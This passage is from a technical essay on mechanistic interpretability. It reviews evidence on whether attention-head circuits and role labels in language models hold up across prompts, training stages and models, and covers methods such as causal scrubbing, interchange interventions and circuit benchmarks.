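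The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly reduce performance. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover, 19.1, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Forcing only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. As the indirect-object circuit predicts, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

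This is strong evidence that the inhibition heads can affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium can identify which colours to suppress, because the researchers chose them.

The two circuits share 25 heads, while random sets of the same sizes (29 and 28 heads out of 384) would share about two. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a similar chance baseline to decide whether two tasks share heads. It also requires each shared head to rank highly on both tasks separately, with unrelated content, and to pass a patching test.

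Circuits for different tasks can overlap more than chance would predict simply because some components are needed for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and indirect objects, in five models. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the search method. Most of the overlap examined came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 14 MLPs but only three heads. The finding therefore weakens claims about heads less than claims about whole circuits. Still, shared heads are better evidence of a shared algorithm if an unrelated task doesn't use them. Merullo and colleagues note, for example, that the GPT-2 Small circuit for completing a range of years has essentially no heads in common with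 the indirect-object circuit.

### Later stages of training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it over. The model's performance stayed about the same.

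Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed as well. They worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training, then measured each of its steps at earlier checkpoints. If, for example, ablating everything that feeds the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' input to them lowers it by 1.2, the S-inhibition step scores 60%. Once the circuit had formed, scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They didn't change sharply when individual heads swapped roles.

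In this case different heads carried out the same algorithm, the reverse of what happened with the reworded prompts. But a score of 50% means that other components account for half of a step's effect. The measurements also show only how well the final algorithm describes an earlier checkpoint, so they cannot show whether that checkpoint used an additional algorithm.

Much less is known about models trained to reason at length before answering. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared Qwen models before and after such training. After distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, about two thirds of the heads in the original circuits were still active, and the circuits had gained many new heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ablating some of these new "reasoning heads" lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%,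 or one problem out of 30. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

The prompts also make the label "reasoning head" doubtful. The circuits come from contrasting the openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so a head could enter a circuit by influencing the style of the opening. Park and colleagues didn't track heads with known roles, such as rule-locating heads, through this training.

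### Other models

Head 9.9 in one model shares only its position with head 9.9 in another, so only a role can carry over between models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selects the head in each model whose ablation most weakens the preference for the right name over the repeated one. This is head 8.9 in a model with 160 million parameters, 12.12 in one with 410 million and 11.0 in one with a billion. All three heads attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lower that name's logit.

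Other results are less consistent. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, sorted heads by their attention patterns in three models of similar size and ablated each group on the same indirect-object prompts. The group whose ablation reduced accuracy most was different in each model. It was the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B (a drop of 82 percentage points), the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B (32 points) and the name movers in OLMoE (18 points).

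In Pythia 1B, ablating five apparent name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, although Tigges and colleagues found name movers important throughout the Pythia family. Redundancy might explain some of this disagreement, because ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while ablating both groups together lowered it by 53. Xu's numbers also need checking, because Xu reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%.

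Agreement between models can also be misleading, since tests with similar prompts tend to identify similar heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads and context-matching heads in Qwen2.5 models, and reports both kinds in four other models tested in the same way. If a task can be solved only by finding an earlier match, any model that solves it must contain something that finds matches. The replication shows that the models handle this task alike, but it doesn't show that the heads have the same function in other text. The same limit applies to the four families of heads that Hong and colleagues found in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

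The labelling method can also make head roles appear to agree across prompts and models. Chen and colleagues report finding splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads in all four of their models, whether the facts or the expression came first in the prompt. But their method gave every selected head one of these three labels, and ablation clearly distinguished the groups only in the Qwen3 models.

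Testing heads on prompts that weren't used to choose them gives better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues chose heads using problems made of letters and symbolic rules, then removed them and tested the models on established benchmarks written in ordinary prose. Accuracy fell to about chance on ProofWriter and to nearly zero on ProntoQA. The heads matter outside the original format, but the below-chance score on ProntoQA suggests that the models lost more than the ability to deduce.

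Even this kind of test can be hard to interpret when the tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had effects on natural-language prompts. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine evidence, or they might only help produce "yes" or "no".

Researchers can also train the same model several times from different random starting weights and compare the results. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that claims about universal circuits need this comparison, because a single trained model may not be representative. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads, which have a simple role, appeared at roughly the same point in every training run of Pythia-14M.

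### A stable operation under different names

Defenders of role labels can reply that a head may perform the same low-level operation everywhere, and that only its usefulness, and therefore its name, depends on the task. Copy suppression, for example, works against the right answer when GPT-2 Small completes indirect-object sentences, but Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models with the same task. The Pythia models already predict both names when these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

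This reply preserves the idea that heads have stable functions, but it gives little support to logical labels. Matching, copying and suppressing have the best evidence of transfer, as the deflationary view predicts. The reply would support a label such as "logical-operator head" only if the stable operation itself depended on the meaning of "and" or "or".

Researchers also have to specify the operation before the new test. Otherwise they could describe almost any behaviour in terms general enough to fit, such as "attends to relevant tokens". Even a well-specified operation may cover only part of what a head does. Head 9.9, for example, reliably copies the name it attends to, but which name that is depends on cues that vary from prompt to prompt.

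### Making a claim without naming a prompt set

Controlled prompts can show that a head copies names when the task requires it. A researcher would also have to measure how much of the head's activity in ordinary text consists of copying names before calling it a name mover in general. Suppose a head copies the right name in 95% of test sentences, but name copying accounts for only 10% of its effect across a large sample of text. The label "name mover" would fit the head's role in the test sentences but leave out most of what it does in other text.

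The work on head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small comes closest to meeting this standard, because McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect on web text is explained by copy suppression. The result depended heavily on the metric, so anyone making such a claim still has to specify which one they used.

A head's weights provide evidence about its role that doesn't depend on prompts. Elhelo and Geva used weights to score heads on 20 operations in six models and to generate descriptions of what individual heads do. Human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads. But the scores don't show where a head attends. Researchers still need to run the model on ordinary text to find that out, and they have to run the same measurements on other heads to show that a description is specific to one head.

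Testing a claim about logic also requires varying the operator and the truth values in many kinds of text. For the two logical-operator heads in Gemma-2-27B, a researcher could start with a passage such as "Entry is free for students or pensioners. Ana is a student". The researcher would replace "or" with "and", change which conditions Ana meets, and check whether the heads' output changes as the rule requires. Measuring the same heads on phrases such as "tea or coffee", where nothing follows from the "or", would show how much of their activity is related to inference.

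## Whether one circuit and one algorithm fit the evidence

More than one circuit may pass the same tests. If two circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, and only one contains a head that seems to compute "or", the tests don't show that the model relies on that head. Different series of logical steps can also fit the same components, so finding a circuit doesn't establish which algorithm it carries out.

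### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Such a network could combine "A or B" with "A and B", or it could combine "A and not B" with "B and not A". Both procedures give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps.

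The researchers listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85 circuits, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, not counting trivial differences such as swapping 0 and 1.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To count as a match, changing the neurons had to affect the output just as changing the intermediate result would. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

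As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits that could explain a network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a language model that has to do many things might allow fewer explanations per neuron. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

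These networks have no attention heads, and some of the circuits probably differ only by a harmless connection. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Several valid explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. Claims about logical heads need more than successful prediction or control, because "applies 'or'" and "copies a true fact" are competing explanations of the same behaviour. Kadu and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Joshi and colleagues and by Lin and Liu, that call on researchers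 to state what their interventions can identify. For a logical head, that would mean listing the rival labels the experiment could have ruled out.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
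- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two of the circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so their correct structure is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of tokens that are "x".

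| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Ranges of years | fail | fail | fail |

The indirect-object circuit's failure on equivalence is unsurprising, since Wang and colleagues had already measured a 13% shortfall. Its failure on minimality doesn't contradict their minimality test, because they tested heads rather than connections and could remove other heads before testing each one. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of this circuit's connections, and about half of the year-range circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness, so smaller circuits fit these behaviours about as well as the published ones.

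The published circuits are still far from arbitrary. Those for indirect objects and ranges of years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But this comparison can't rule out a carefully chosen rival circuit. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits pass.

### Circuits found on resampled prompts

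Automated searches add another source of variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied attribution patching with integrated gradients on three tasks: indirect objects, verb agreement and ranges of years. They drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits' connections, $E_1$ and $E_2$, with the Jaccard index:

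$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average overlap over three models and all tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 connections at this overlap. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is at least 0.8.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When connections in GPT-2 Small were patched exactly, without gradient estimates, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With gradient estimates, the variation often exceeded the average effect.

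The circuit found also depends on the search settings. For ranges of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about a fifth of prompts, but the two shared only three connections. For indirect objects, every setting produced a circuit whose answer differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts, so differences between these circuits are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be unique.

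Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability, which more prompts or better estimates could reduce, from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data. Their index counts every connection equally, so a stable core could exist inside a changing circuit. The indirect-object circuit may have such a core, since Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 heads when they repeated the search by hand on reworded prompts.

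### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a stricter test of a circuit's interpretation. An ordinary faithfulness test leaves the outputs of the circuit's heads intact, but causal scrubbing also replaces those outputs wherever the hypothesis implies that doing so makes no difference.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a head passes the truth value of "A or B" to the answer position and that no other head matters. The test then works as follows:

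1. Take a prompt in which only A is true.
2. Replace the head's output with its output on a random prompt where "A or B" is also true, such as one where only B is true.
3. Replace every other head's output with its output on an unrelated prompt.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

If the hypothesis also specifies what the head reads, researchers apply the same replacements to each of its inputs.

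A large drop in performance means the answer depends on something the hypothesis left out. The toy OR head described earlier would pass, because its output is almost the same whether one fact is true or both are. A head that points to whichever fact is true could fail, because in Hong and colleagues' problems, swapping in its output from a prompt where B is true could make the model start its proof with "B" instead of "A". Causal scrubbing could therefore help distinguish a head that computes "or" from one that finds a true fact.

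The method only tests replacements that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis holds that every detail of the prompt matters, there are no such replacements to test, so it passes automatically. Researchers also need to test changes that should alter the answer.

### Swapping one truth value at a time

Interchange interventions are a form of activation patching in which an explicit algorithm determines what the answer should be after each patch. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the underlying theory as a common language for the field, partly to guard against "just-so" stories about models. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

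Suppose a model reports the truth value of "A or B", and researchers propose that a certain head holds the truth value of A. To test this, they run the model on a base prompt but replace the head's output with its output on a source prompt. If they are right, the model should report the truth value of "A or B" with A taken from the source prompt and B from the base prompt. The table compares this prediction with that of a rival hypothesis, that the head holds the final answer.

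| Base prompt | Normal answer | Head holds A; source has A true, B false | Head holds A; source has A false, B true | Head holds the answer; either source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | true | true | true | true |
| only A true | true | true | false | true |
| only B true | true | true | true | true |
| neither true | false | true | false | true |

Patching in a false A separates the two hypotheses when B is false in the base prompt. A head that holds A should then produce "false", while a head that holds the finished answer should produce "true". Patching in a true A can't separate them, because both hypotheses predict "true" in every row.

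Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm. The base and the source can each be any of the four kinds of prompt, which gives 16 combinations. A head that holds A matches the algorithm in all 16, while a head that holds the finished answer matches in 12. A head with no effect also matches in 12, because the answer should change in only four. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be no evidence for the hypothesis, and researchers should report each row separately. Hong and colleagues' prompts, which always had one true and one false premise, cover only the middle two rows.

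### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found these intermediate results along directions in the network's activations, but could not find them in any group of neurons.

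Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which maps are allowed. For example, a circuit might check the first pair and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without ever checking the second pair separately. But the second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair equals the final answer, so a map can recover the missing result by comparing those two values. With that map, the circuit would count as checking both pairs.

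*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it. The main conditions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The map can then act as a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and replacing them with ones that produce the answer the algorithm requires.

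Their experiments with Pythia models show that this is a practical problem. The algorithm they tested solves indirect-object sentences by tracking whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy when the map was flexible. These models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied most of the algorithm.

One reply is to test maps on new material. The flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and they consider such generalisation crucial. Geiger and colleagues also connect questions about implementation to generalisation and prediction. Another reply is to allow only linear maps. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitively appealing but can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored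 higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to find a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, patching the learned feature from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" should make "are" more likely. The intervention worked well in Pythia-1B, although the model doesn't follow the rule.

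The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls the verb's number. The researchers call this combination a parasite feature. It resembles the dormant routes described earlier, but the direction that controls the output can be one the model normally uses.

The same problem can go unnoticed when the algorithm is more plausible. For two-digit addition, the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. In "The sum of 27 and 64 is", switching this variable off should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear map in Llama-3.1-8B that could make such changes. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them for addition. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage.

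They also suggest checking where ordinary prompts lie. For genuine number agreement, prompts with singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For a parasite feature, the two groups are separate, but both lie in a region where the output doesn't change, and only the intervention moves them out of it.

Patching a head's whole output requires no learned map, so this objection doesn't affect the whole-head experiments on logic problems. But whole-head patching is less precise, because it also replaces any other information the head carries. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under matching interventions, the agreement may not show which components represent each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)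 adds that one network and one algorithm can have several valid alignments.

### A transformer that solves logic problems

Researchers can test an algorithm more completely in a small model trained on a single logical task. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, so it had at most 32 possible assignments of truth values. The model was right 99.76% of the time.

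They propose that the first layer parses the formula into clauses and that the second tries out different assignments. To test such a proposal, they set out four axioms, each of which must hold for all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

- **Component equivalence:** given the same earlier results, each layer and the corresponding step of the algorithm produce the same result.
- **Prefix equivalence:** the algorithm, run from the beginning, agrees with the network after every step.
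- **Component replaceability:** replacing one layer with its step in the algorithm leaves the network's answer unchanged.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing everything up to a given layer also leaves the answer unchanged.

Two functions translate between the network and the algorithm: $\alpha$ turns activations into symbols, and $\gamma$ turns symbols back into activations. If $t(x)$ is the network's answer, $t_{<i}$ and $t_{>i}$ are the layers before and after layer $i$, and $h_i$ is the algorithm's step, component replaceability requires

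$$\Pr\left[t(x) = t_{>i}\left(\gamma_i\left(h_i\left(\alpha_{i-1}\left(t_{<i}(x)\right)\right)\right)\right)\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The prefix axioms matter because small errors can add up. If two steps are each wrong on 3% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on up to 6%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known earlier analysis of a model that does modular addition checked its steps only one at a time.

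The first layer has a single head. At the second variable of each clause, it attends mainly to that clause's two variables, which fits the idea that it gathers the clause in one place. The four heads in the second layer attend mostly to the positions where the clauses are stored. The researchers couldn't tell from these heads' attention patterns how the model determines whether the formula can be true, which is the step that most deserves to be called logical, so they fitted decision trees to work out what the layer does.

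Palumbo and colleagues present evidence that their interpretation satisfies the axioms. They call the axioms necessary but perhaps not always sufficient, so another algorithm might also satisfy them.

### Benchmarks for circuits and variables

The algorithm a language model uses isn't known in advance, so benchmarks have to measure success indirectly. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. It separately tests methods for finding circuits and methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. Attribution and learned masks did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

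*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition based on this benchmark. The competition scored circuits by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Combining several methods worked well. Filtering out components with unstable effects also worked well, which supports the case for resampling.

For variables, the competition's largest improvements came from methods that used non-linear functions or MLPs in training. These gains are harder to interpret, because a flexible map can score well by performing part of the algorithm's computation on its own. The carry variable that led to a parasite feature in Llama-3.1-8B also comes from this benchmark, so a method could raise its score on that task by combining two unrelated directions, without finding anything the model uses to add.
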